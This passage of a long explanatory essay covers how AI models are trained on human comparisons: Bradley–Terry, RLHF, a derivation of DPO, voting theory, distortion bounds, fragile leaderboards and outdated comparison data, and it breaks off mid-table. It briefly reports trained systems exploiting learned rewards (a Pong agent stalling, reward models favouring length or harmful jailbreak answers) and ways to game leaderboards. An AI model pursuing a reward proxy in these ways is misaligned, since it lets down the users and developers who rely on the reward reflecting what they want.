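The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points lower. After each batch of comparisons, the program adjusts the network to raise the chosen answers' scores relative to those of the rejected answers. Each comparison contributes to this adjustment in proportion to the probability the network gave to the rejected answer being chosen, which is 12, 50 and 88 percent in these three cases.

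The same network scores every answer, so training it on a comparison between two poems also changes the scores of poems nobody has compared. The network generalizes from whatever distinguished the chosen answers from the rejected ones, which may not be what the judges cared about. If the judges preferred clear explanations and the clear ones were usually longer, the network may learn to reward length. Lambert warns that subtle biases like this pass from the data into the model.

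As on a leaderboard, the comparisons determine only the differences between scores, but here they do so only among answers to the same question. If a poem scores 3 and an answer about taxes scores 1, that doesn't mean the poem is better.

### From backflips to chatbots

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this approach could work for complex behavior with a reasonable amount of human effort. One example was teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognize but hard to reward with a formula. The researchers watched pairs of one- or two-second clips of the robot and picked the better clip. A neural network learned to predict their choices, while the robot's control program learned to get high scores from that network. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do repeated backflips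 and land upright. The method adjusted the Bradley–Terry model by assuming that judges answer at random 10 percent of the time, since people make mistakes even on obvious pairs.

The team collected new comparisons throughout training, and results were poor when they used only comparisons from the beginning. In the video game Pong, the program being trained sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it kept the ball in play almost forever. Another program judged the clips in this test and always preferred the one with the higher game score, so the preferences could not have changed. The early comparisons went out of date because the program being trained began to behave in ways they didn't cover.

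*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, a general-purpose language model. The company hired 40 contractors to write example answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked different answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model. Finally, the language model produced new answers, the reward model scored them, and the training program made high-scoring answers more likely. This last step is reinforcement learning, and the whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

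The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to a GPT-3 model of the same size about 85 percent of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Contractors who had not supplied any training data preferred InstructGPT about as often, so the reward model had learned more than the tastes of the people who trained it. Ouyang and colleagues said the model reflected the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than human values in general. They also noted that developers can repeat the process with comparisons of the newest model's answers, although most of their own comparisons used answers from models trained only on the example answers.

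### The penalty for moving away

A reward model is only reliable for answers similar to those judges have compared. If the language model pursues a high score without any limit, it can end up with strange answers that score well by mistake, or with the same high-scoring answer every time. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a given question, let q(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, p(y) the probability that the model in training gives it, and r(y) its reward. Training tries to maximize the average, over the model's own answers, of

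r(y) − β · log(p(y) / q(y))

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far p has moved from q. The number β sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose only two answers are possible. The starting model gives A 20 percent of the time and B 80 percent, and A's reward is one point higher. If β is 0.5, the best trade-off is to give A 65 percent of the time. If β is 5, the best share for A is 23 percent, close to the starting 20 percent. If β is 0.1, it is more than 99.9 percent.

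### Direct preference optimization

Reinforcement learning is complicated and can be unstable. Rafailov and colleagues developed direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses an analytical solution to the penalized objective to avoid both reinforcement learning and a separate reward model.

First, bring the reward inside the logarithm. The quantity to maximize becomes

−β · log( p(y) / (q(y) · e^(r(y)/β)) )

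The expression q(y) · e^(r(y)/β) is the starting model's probability, scaled up for answers with high rewards. These values don't add up to one, so call their sum over all possible answers Z and divide by it:

p*(y) = q(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

This is a proper set of probabilities. With it, the quantity to maximize is

β · log Z − β · log(p(y) / p*(y))

Z doesn't depend on p, so training can't change the first term. The average of log(p(y)/p*(y)) over the model's answers is again a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when p and p* are identical. The best model is therefore p*. In the two-answer example, if B's reward is 0, A's scaled value is 0.2 · e² = 1.48 and B's is 0.8. Their sum, Z, is 2.28, so A's probability under p* is 1.48/2.28, or 65 percent.

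Next, solve the formula for the reward:

r(y) = β · log(p*(y) / q(y)) + β · log Z

Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a comparison respond to the same question, so β · log Z is the same for both and cancels:

r(chosen) − r(rejected) = β · log(p*(chosen) / q(chosen)) − β · log(p*(rejected) / q(rejected))

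In the example, 0.5 · log(0.65/0.20) − 0.5 · log(0.35/0.80) comes to 1.0, which recovers the one-point difference in reward from the probabilities alone. The term that cancels is the same for every answer to a question, so comparisons between those answers cannot determine it.

The last step is to put this difference into the reward-model loss, with the model in training, p, in place of the ideal p*:

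loss = −log σ( β · log(p(chosen) / q(chosen)) − β · log(p(rejected) / q(rejected)) )

Developers can now train the language model directly on the comparisons, using direct preference optimization (DPO). Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with the largest changes for pairs that the model still orders wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate. Like the ranking methods above, DPO doesn't use the dates of comparisons, though some later versions give comparisons different weights depending on their age.

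The derivation shows that both methods have the same ideal solution if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the language model is flexible enough, but not that they give the same results in practice. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores new answers as the language model changes, while DPO learns only from the recorded pairs. In the original tests, on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries of Reddit posts above human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for reinforcement learning.

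GPT-4 was a somewhat unreliable judge, though. Comparing the two methods' summaries directly, human judges chose DPO's 58 percent of the time. GPT-4 chose them 47 percent of the time when asked only which summary covered the important points better, and 54 percent when also asked to consider concision.

### Comparison data in 2026

Developers don't need comparisons to train a model when a program can check the result, as with a math problem that has a known answer or code that must pass a test. According to Lambert, they use preferences when there is no right answer, for instance to decide which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder.

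Some comparisons no longer need a judge. Developers can use a correct solution as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer. To teach a model to follow instructions, they can, for example, ask it to describe the ocean in lowercase letters, ask again without that condition, and label the lowercase answer as the better one. Lambert reports that such pairs can work better than judgments of quality in narrow areas like these.

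Human comparisons still support a large business. Lambert estimates that a typical contract for human data costs about $500,000 and that buyers discard much of the first batches. Arena, the company behind the leaderboard that began as Chatbot Arena, reached annualized revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within eight months of starting to sell comparison tests to businesses. The companies that train the leading models seldom publish their data or how they collected it, so it is hard to say how much comparisons contribute to those models, and outsiders can't check whether a finished model follows the instructions its judges received.

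### What one number leaves out

A reward model has to combine every quality of an answer, such as helpfulness, honesty, tone and length, into one number, and sometimes no single number can be right. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks why the sky is blue. One answer explains it scientifically and another would suit a five-year-old. If half the judges imagine an adult asking and half imagine a child, the two answers get equal scores, although no judge thought they were equally good. Missing context may be one reason two people judging the same pair of answers sometimes agree only about 65 percent of the time.

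Their remedy is to give the reward model the context along with the question and the answer. The context might be a criterion, a description of the situation or a profile of the user. The same answer can then have a high score for a child and a low one for a physicist. Pitis and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated gap between two answers is at most the error the model would make with the right context plus the error from assuming the wrong one.

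To measure the first part, they had GPT-4 Turbo write over 20,000 examples in which changing the context reverses the preference. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, and which essay is better depends on whether the user wants nutritional and historical facts or an account of the economic effects. Without the context, a reward model with 7 billion parameters picked the right answer 51 percent of the time. With the context, it was right 87 percent of the time. Training on examples of this kind raised that to 98.5 percent.

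These examples were designed to be easy to judge with the context. On a dataset from another research group, the same model scored 52 percent without context, 68 percent with it, and 79 percent after the extra training. So reward models can use context, but ordinary ones often don't use it fully.

The second part of the error is harder to remove because users rarely explain their whole situation. If the context stated which answer the user prefers, scoring would be trivial, but finding that context would be as hard as the original problem. A profile that applies to many questions is more practical, and Pitis and colleagues found that a model could infer a useful one from 16 to 32 of a user's choices.

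## Combining the comparisons of people who disagree

A description of the user or the situation can explain some disagreements, but people also disagree because they want different things. Anyone who needs a single ranking then has to choose an aggregation rule, which is a procedure for combining the comparisons of many judges.

The most familiar rule takes each pair separately. A beats B in a majority comparison if more than half of the judges prefer A. An item that beats every other item is the Condorcet winner, but there may not be one. The three judges mentioned earlier rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, so majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, leaving ties aside, a Condorcet winner always exists when there is no cycle. There can also be a winner when there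 is a cycle among the other items.

Other rules give an answer even when the majority preferences form a cycle, although the answer may be a tie. Copeland's rule ranks items by how many opponents they beat in majority comparisons. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the judges' answers. The Borda count gives an item one point each time a judge places another item below it. If every judge compares every pair, an item's Borda count is its number of wins.

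### Two winners from the same answers

Suppose 51 judges rank A over B over C, and 49 rank B over C over A. Each judge compares all three pairs, so each item appears in 200 comparisons.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents beaten by majority | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Comparisons won, out of 200 | 102 | 149 | 49 |
| Bradley–Terry score, with A set to 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.80 |

A is the Condorcet winner, beating each rival by 51 votes to 49. Kemeny's rule also puts A first, because the ranking ABC contradicts 98 answers and the next best, BAC, contradicts 100. The Borda count and a pooled Bradley–Terry fit both put B first, because B has the most wins. The Bradley–Terry fit predicts that B will beat A 67 percent of the time, but B does so 49 percent of the time.

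The argument for A is that most judges prefer it to anything else, so if the group chose B, a majority would vote to replace it with A. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes a similar case in which three out of five people like blue best, but red wins the Borda count by 7 to 6, and calls the result counterintuitive.

B's lead also depends on C being in the list. Without C, A wins 51 to 49 under every rule above. If A and B were AI models from two companies, and C were a slightly worse version of B, B's maker would move B into first place by entering C on the leaderboard. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this sensitivity to near-duplicates among the known weaknesses of Borda.

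The argument for B is that everyone ranks it first or second, while 49 judges put A last. A majority comparison also counts a 51–49 win the same as a 100–0 win. Two of A's supporters changing sides, or a small change in who answers, would be enough to reverse both of A's wins. The Borda count uses the size of each margin and tends to favor options that most people find acceptable.

The better result for the group depends on how strongly people prefer one option to another, which the comparisons don't measure. If each step down a judge's ranking lowers an option's value by the same amount, B is better on average. But suppose A's supporters value A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0, while the others value B at 10, C at 9 and A at 8. A is now worth 9.0 on average and B 5.4, although the rankings haven't changed.

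### What Arrow's theorem rules out

It would be nice to find a rule that avoids all these problems. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more items, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings and always produces a consistent ranking, without cycles.
- If every judge prefers X to Y, the group ranking puts X above Y.
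- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how the judges order X and Y.
- No single judge's ranking always decides the result.

Majority comparisons fail the first condition because they can produce cycles, and Borda fails the third. In the example, suppose the 49 judges who put A last move it to second, so they now rank B over A over C. No judge has changed the order of A and B, but A now has 151 wins to B's 149 and takes first place. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a similar theorem holds for rules that only pick a winner, so giving up the full ranking doesn't avoid the problem.

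*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem and a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen to training AI on human feedback. Sen showed that if at least two people each get the final say over some choice, no rule can handle every combination of preferences and also respect every unanimous preference.

These results show that no rule is perfect, but not how often or how badly a given rule goes wrong. For example, majority cycles can't occur if an odd number of judges differ only in how long they like answers to be, and each likes an answer less the further it is from their ideal length. Arrow's theorem is also about rankings, so it doesn't cover methods that ask how much people would pay for the better answer, though those methods have to assume that a dollar is worth the same to everyone. The theorem also concerns a single ranking for everyone, while a chatbot can give different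 people different answers. Some other conditions from voting theory don't carry over to reward models at all. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) gives the example of the condition that an option ranked first by most voters should win, which has no clear meaning for a model that scores answers without choosing a winner.

### Reward learning as a Borda count

Developers who train a reward model on many people's comparisons are using a voting rule, though they rarely think of it that way. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry model fit to comparisons with "hidden context" ranks items by Borda count. Hidden context is anything that influences a judge's answer but is missing from the model's input, such as the judge's identity or, if preferences change over time, the date.

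This follows from the rule that, at the best-fitting scores, each item's expected wins equal its actual wins. If judges compare every pair equally often, an item with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so it has more expected wins. The scores must therefore rank the items in the same order as their actual wins.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a model that can give any score to any item. The assumption about pairs matters a lot. In the example with 51 and 49 judges, the Bradley–Terry fit would put A first if the pair A–B came up more than about 25 times as often as each of the other pairs. Real reward models don't meet these conditions exactly, so they are better described as behaving like a Borda count than as being one.

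Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose that 80 percent of users lose one point of value when the chatbot mentions the grants, and 20 percent gain 20 points. Mentioning the grants is worth 3.2 points per user on average, but 80 percent of the comparisons favor the response without them, so the chatbot learns to leave them out.

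In effect, a Borda count replaces each person's utility for an item with the share of other items that the person ranks below it. This shrinks extreme preferences, which is bad for the low-income students but could be good if a few people intensely want something harmful. The learned order matches the order of average utilities if people's deviations from the average are independent and identically distributed across items, with no unusual gaps in the distribution. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons like these.

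Borda also gives judges a reason to lie. If A's 51 supporters all claimed to prefer C to B, A would have 102 wins, C 100 and B 98, and A would come first.

The researchers tested the effect of hidden context on a dataset from Anthropic in which judges chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. They checked which answers reward models scored higher for jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher 52 percent of the time, and one trained on both halves did so 25 percent of the time. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons did so 4 percent of the time, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

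To address this, they learn a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide distribution suggests that hidden context matters for that answer. When they judged each answer by the bottom end of its distribution, the better of two versions preferred the harmful answer 13 percent of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 percent. The benefit came from using the bottom end, because without it both versions preferred harmful answers more often than the ordinary model did.

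*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that reward learning does follow majorities if a single judge labels each comparison. This contradicts the previous point less than it seems to. If each pair has only one answer, that answer is automatically the majority, and an item that wins all its comparisons also has the most wins. But one judge's answer is weak evidence of what most people would choose.

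### When the fit overrides a unanimous preference

A pooled Bradley–Terry fit with a separate score for each item respects unanimity when judges compare all pairs equally often. If everyone prefers X to Y, X has more wins and so gets a higher score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can fail when the scores have to be computed from features.

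"Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback" considers linear utility functions and two conditions. Pareto optimality requires the result to put X above Y whenever every judge does. Pairwise majority consistency requires the result to match the majority on every pair, if a linear function can produce such a ranking. The paper proves that fitting a linear function by minimizing a loss can violate both conditions, for a broad class of convex losses that includes the Bradley–Terry loss. This holds even if every judge gives a complete ranking and each judge's preferences fit a linear function exactly.

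Here is a small example based on the idea of their proof. Answers differ in detail and warmth. Sixty percent of judges like both equally, while 40 percent want as little detail as possible and don't care about warmth. There are four answers:

| Answer | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.001 | 0.0015 |

Everyone prefers D to C, the first group because the extra warmth outweighs the lost detail and the second because D has less detail. But the best-fitting weights are roughly 0.2 for detail and 0.1 for warmth, which puts C above D. The function has only two weights, and maximum likelihood sets them mainly to fit the large gaps between A, B and the other two answers, on which the groups disagree. The tiny gap between C and D hardly affects the fit. This mistake is minor because C and D are nearly identical, but it shows that the fitted function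 can rank two answers in the wrong order even when everyone agrees on which is better.

Counting only which side has the majority on each pair, and ignoring the size of the margin, restores majority consistency. However, Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule that uses only this information can violate Pareto optimality. They propose a rule that first fixes the order of every pair on which all judges agree. It then fills the ranking from the top, considering at each position the items that some linear function could place there and choosing the one with the highest Copeland score. This rule satisfies both conditions and is practical to compute. They present it as theory and did not try to outperform existing training methods. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports a practical algorithm that violates the two conditions less often than a linear Bradley–Terry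 fit, on both synthetic and real preferences. The algorithm still needs a faster version for large sets of items.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves that Pareto optimality can fail not only for linear functions but also for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitable limits on their weights. The counterexamples need more items as the function becomes more flexible (eight are enough for polynomials of degree two), so the proof doesn't show that a large network would make such mistakes on real data.

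They also found that linear functions do respect unanimity when there are at least two judges with different preferences, the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly, and the two items in every comparison are the same distance apart. Even then, majority consistency can fail. No real dataset looks like this, but the result suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing or reweighting comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy think this matters most when the "judges" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, because large groups of people are rarely unanimous.

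### How much average utility can be lost

Conditions like these are either met or not, so they don't show how much harm a method does. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure that harm in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They assume that every user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer and chooses between answers according to a personal Bradley–Terry model, in which a number β sets how reliably choices follow utilities. With β = 5, a user who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3 percent of the time. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users get half the average utility they could have had.

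Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose 20 percent of users value answer A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80 percent value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. With β = 5, A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, because the minority nearly always chooses it and the majority, whose preference is weak, rejects it only 62 percent of the time. All the other answers tie with each other. The comparisons therefore look as if nobody had a preference, but A's average utility is 0.20, which is 2.5 times the 0.08 of every other answer. With many answers to choose from, a method could pick A only by luck and would usually pick one of the others.

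The general limit is

β/2 · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is 1.08 for β = 1 and 2.53 for β = 5. No method can guarantee a lower distortion if each user makes one comparison and there are many answers. If users make several, the limit still applies to any method that rarely picks an item that loses every majority comparison. Borda's distortion is at most the square of this limit, or 6.4 for β = 5, and for large β it is at least about β, roughly twice the limit.

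The penalty for moving away from the starting model makes training a language model harder. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of reinforcement learning from human feedback can then grow exponentially with β, as can that of DPO. In their example, nearly all comparisons involve an answer that the starting model almost never gives. The penalty keeps that answer rare, so training effectively chooses between two others, whose scores mostly reflect how each did against the rare answer. An answer that a tiny minority loves can therefore score higher than one that is worth far more to the average user.

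A different method, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the lowest possible distortion with or without this constraint. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat more than half the time. Without a constraint, it would always choose A in the example with 51 and 49 judges. In the cycle with three judges, it would choose each option a third of the time.

These are worst cases, and the one for reinforcement learning depends on comparisons of responses that differ greatly from what the starting model produces. It is not known how bad the distortion can get when the responses come from the starting model itself, which is closer to how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. The approach also assumes that one person's utility of 1 is worth the same as another's.

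Much of the loss comes from giving everyone the same thing. If half of users value only one answer and half value only another, any fixed mix gives an average utility of 0.5, while giving each user their favorite gives 1. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method that uses information about which groups a chatbot's users belong to, and these groups may overlap. With enough comparisons, the method matches the best possible worst-case guarantee for every group at once. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. In the group that fared worst, the average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Giving different people different things isn't possible when there is only one thing to give, such as a single kidney.

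### How few votes decide first place

Public leaderboards also have a more mundane problem: the top models are often nearly tied. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the Bradley–Terry model to confirm the change.

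| Source of comparisons | Comparisons | Removals that changed the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (building websites) | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (expert judges) | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

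On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved one version of GPT-4 from second place to first, above another version. In both votes, it had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. MT-bench was much more robust, perhaps because it uses expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions, though it also covers only six models.

The figure of 0.003 percent sounds alarming, but it describes the worst possible choice of votes. Losing two random votes would almost never matter. The basketball results show that close contests are fragile in other fields too. And since models with overlapping error margins may share a rank on Chatbot Arena, the site doesn't necessarily present such a narrow lead as a real difference. (Error margins are not a complete defense, because Huang and colleagues found leaderboards where removing a small share of votes cost a model its place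 as sole leader even with margins taken into account.)

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, also tried reversing votes, and three reversals were enough to change the leader on the same Chatbot Arena data. They needed five removals where Huang and colleagues needed two, so these numbers are upper limits on the fewest changes needed. Making two neighboring models swap places with clearly separated error margins took 13 times as many changes on average. Random changes hardly affected the order of the whole list, but changing fewer than 1 percent of the comparisons, chosen for their influence, could disrupt it substantially.

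### Leaderboards for users with different needs

Even a stable leaderboard can leave many users without a model they like. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) compares two imaginary populations choosing among six models, a to f. In the first, 60 percent of users rank them abcdef and 40 percent rank them in the reverse order. In the second, rankings vary, but every user's favorite is a, b or c. Every pairwise result is the same in both populations, so a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the models abcdef for both. If users try only the top three, everyone in the second population will find their favorite, but 40 percent of the first will find only the three models they like least.

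One proposal is to require local stability, which means that for any number k, no more than 1/k of users should prefer the same model outside the top k to every model in it. The ranking for the divided population breaks this rule at k = 3, because 40 percent of users, more than a third, prefer f to all of the top three. Moving f into the top three would fix this.

Since the pairwise totals are identical, no rule that uses only those totals can tell the two populations apart, so the leaderboard has to collect several comparisons from the same user. The proposed algorithm looks for a small set of models that represents many users well, sets those users aside, and repeats with the rest. The number of comparisons it needs from each user grows roughly in proportion to k.

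Haghtalab and colleagues prove only a weak guarantee. For a full ranking, it allows the share of dissatisfied users to be about 64 times the target of 1/k, which is above 100% for a list of 20 models. The algorithm did much better in simulations. They took the top 20 models in LMArena's data and simulated users whose preferences clustered around the rankings for 20 kinds of prompt. The Bradley–Terry ranking broke the rule for the top five when users within a cluster were fairly similar, and also for the top four when they were very similar. The new algorithm's rankings satisfied the rule at every length. However, the simulated users always gave consistent answers, which real visitors don't. The method also can't use existing votes, because it has to choose each user's next comparison based on their earlier ones.

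### The case for a single ranking

Still, there are good reasons to publish one list. It is simple, and a company choosing a model for all its staff needs a single answer. Visitors can contribute with one vote each, without expertise or a profile. A separate list for every group would divide the votes into smaller samples, with larger errors in each.

Anyone can also test a single set of scores by checking how well it predicts new votes. When one model is much better than another for nearly every purpose, Borda, Copeland and Kemeny will usually rank the two in the same order. The choice of rule matters most when the models are close or users want different things.

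A single ranking is also easy to check. Anyone with the votes can recompute it, and Huang and colleagues needed less than three minutes on an ordinary laptop to test the top places in a dataset of about 50,000 votes. An outsider would find it much harder to verify a ranking that depends on each user's earlier answers and on which comparisons the site selected for them next.

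## What it means for comparison data to be out of date

Anyone with the votes can check the calculation behind a ranking, but that doesn't tell them whether people would still vote the same way. Temporal validity is the degree to which comparisons made earlier still predict the answers that judges would give at the time of use. For a pair of items A and B, it depends on two probabilities:

- the chance that a judge chose A over B when researchers collected the comparisons
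- the chance that a judge would choose A over B when someone uses them, counting only the judges and questions that matter for that use

The data are fully valid for that pair if the two probabilities are equal, and less valid the further apart they are. For a whole dataset, one can average the differences over the pairs that matter.

Under this definition, a ten-year-old comparison is valid if people would still answer the same way, and even a recent one is invalid if they wouldn't. Claude Fable 5 joined several of Arena's leaderboards in June 2026. On July 12, Arena announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) that the model's scores on four of them now reflected only votes from July 1 onward. Arena gave no reason, but it had evidently decided that votes only a few weeks old no longer belonged in the score.

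Whether comparison data is still valid also depends on what it is used for. The kidney survey from 2016 and 2017 is good evidence for a historian studying opinions in those years, even if opinions have changed since. A hospital that wanted to use it to break ties today would have to ask whether people would still give the same answers.

### Pooling old and new answers

Suppose 800 old comparisons favor A 70 percent of the time and 200 new ones favor A 30 percent of the time. In the combined data, A has 560 + 60 = 620 wins out of 1,000, or 62 percent. The usual margin of error is about 3 points, so A appears to win between 59 and 65 percent of the time. But judges today choose A only about 30 percent of the time. A Bradley–Terry fit to all the data puts A ahead by 0.49 in log-odds, while a fit to the new data alone puts B ahead by 0.85.

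The margin of error doesn't account for this problem because it measures only random sampling error and assumes that preferences don't change. The error from pooling is the share of old comparisons times the change in preference, which here is 0.8 × 40 = 32 points. With 8,000 old comparisons instead of 800, the pooled figure would be 69 percent with a margin of 1 point, so the estimate would be less accurate but look three times as precise.

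Old data can still be worth keeping if preferences have changed only a little. The 200 new comparisons alone have a margin of about 6 points. If the old ones had favored A 32 percent of the time, pooling would add an error of 1.6 points but cut the margin to 3 points. Some methods give comparisons less weight as they age, to balance the added error against the smaller margin.

### Five causes

The two probabilities can differ for five reasons: judges change their values, judges learn new facts, the pool of judges changes, the questions change, or the items change.

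A participant in the kidney survey might have a change in values and come to believe that a patient's drinking shouldn't count, without learning anything new about drinking or kidneys. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, looked for something similar among 63 researchers at Duke University, who rated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. The weight that qualities such as originality and clarity carried in the overall ratings stayed about the same, but three weeks is a short time for anyone's values to change.

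People can also want the same thing as before but learn that an item doesn't provide it. A traveler may like a chatbot's hotel suggestion until they try to book and find that the price was wrong. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot's answer right away, and again after they seem to have acted on it. In a two-week trial, eight people gave second ratings for 71 of 182 conversations. When they changed their trust ratings, they mostly lowered them, which they attributed to checking the results rather than to the passing of time. The evidence is weak because there were so few people and six different qualities to rate, but the explanation is plausible, and comparisons collected right after an answer appears can't include what people learn later.

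A change in the pool of judges can change the overall preference even if no individual changes their mind. If programmers choose A 80 percent of the time and everyone else chooses it 20 percent of the time, a pool with 70 percent programmers chooses A 62 percent of the time, and a pool with 30 percent programmers chooses it 38 percent of the time. The pool of judges for Arena's video leaderboards changed. Members of its Discord community could once vote on videos that other people had requested, but by March 2026 Arena had limited voting to the person who wrote the prompt, who knows best what the video was meant to show.

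Visitors to a chatbot leaderboard write the questions, so the questions change as the visitors' interests do. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the share of prompts in Russian on Chatbot Arena rose from 1 percent in April 2023 to 15.7 percent in December 2024. A model that writes poor Russian could therefore lose more votes without getting any worse. Such changes can reverse. Chinese prompts reached 16.4 percent in March 2024, when the site introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and fell to 6.2 percent by January 2025. Votes from before the peak may then represent the current questions better than votes from the peak do.

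Finally, an item can change while its name stays the same. Chen and others (2024), cited in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, documented large differences in behavior between two versions of the same AI service released three months apart. Votes on the first version are weak evidence about the second, even if the judges and questions are identical. Dated names help distinguish versions. When a new version of xAI's image model took over the name grok-imagine-image, Arena added a date to the old version's name.

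### Why reward models fall behind

Developers train a language model to change its answers, which are the items being compared. As training continues, the answers become less like the ones the reward model learned from.

Suppose judges prefer longer answers up to 400 words and shorter ones beyond that. The first language model writes answers of 100 to 300 words, and a simple reward model learns that longer is better, which is correct for every pair it has seen. Training therefore pushes the language model toward longer answers. Once both answers in a pair are over 400 words, the reward model always scores the wrong one higher. The judges would still judge the old pairs the same way, but those comparisons don't cover pairs of long answers, and collecting more comparisons of short answers wouldn't help.

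*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) makes this argument in general form. A reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, so training finds the version that fits best on the answers in the data. A different version would usually fit best on the new answers, and training won't find it even with unlimited data about the old answers.

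The comparisons also get harder as the language model improves, because a judge must choose between two good answers instead of a good one and a bad one. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested one reward model on answers from three successively better sources. Its predictions matched the judges' choices 74, 70 and 67 percent of the time. It had trained on comparisons from all three sources, so Bai and colleagues attributed the decline to harder choices. Falling accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the data are out of date.

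### Collecting comparisons again

The obvious remedy is to collect comparisons of the new answers. Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, did this roughly every week in 2022. They trained the best language model they could, had people compare its answers, added these comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new language model. Because this kind of training tends to make a model's answers less varied, they had people compare answers from several versions of the model at once.

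They also checked that the benefit didn't come only from having more data. They trained one language model using about 44,000 comparisons of early answers and another using the same number, drawn equally from the three sources. Judges clearly preferred the second model.

*Llama 2* (2023) describes a similar process at Meta, which collected over a million comparisons in weekly batches. Before each new round of training, Meta gathered comparisons of the latest model's answers, because the reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" without them. Meta kept the older data too, as well as public datasets about other models' answers, having seen no harm from the public datasets.

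Companies still work this way. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) covers 15 versions of a chat model that Meta developed between January 2024 and April 2025 for conversations with fictional characters. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in each batch on which a reward model agreed with the judges, where guessing would give 50%.

| Latest batch used in training | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
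|---|---|---|---|---|
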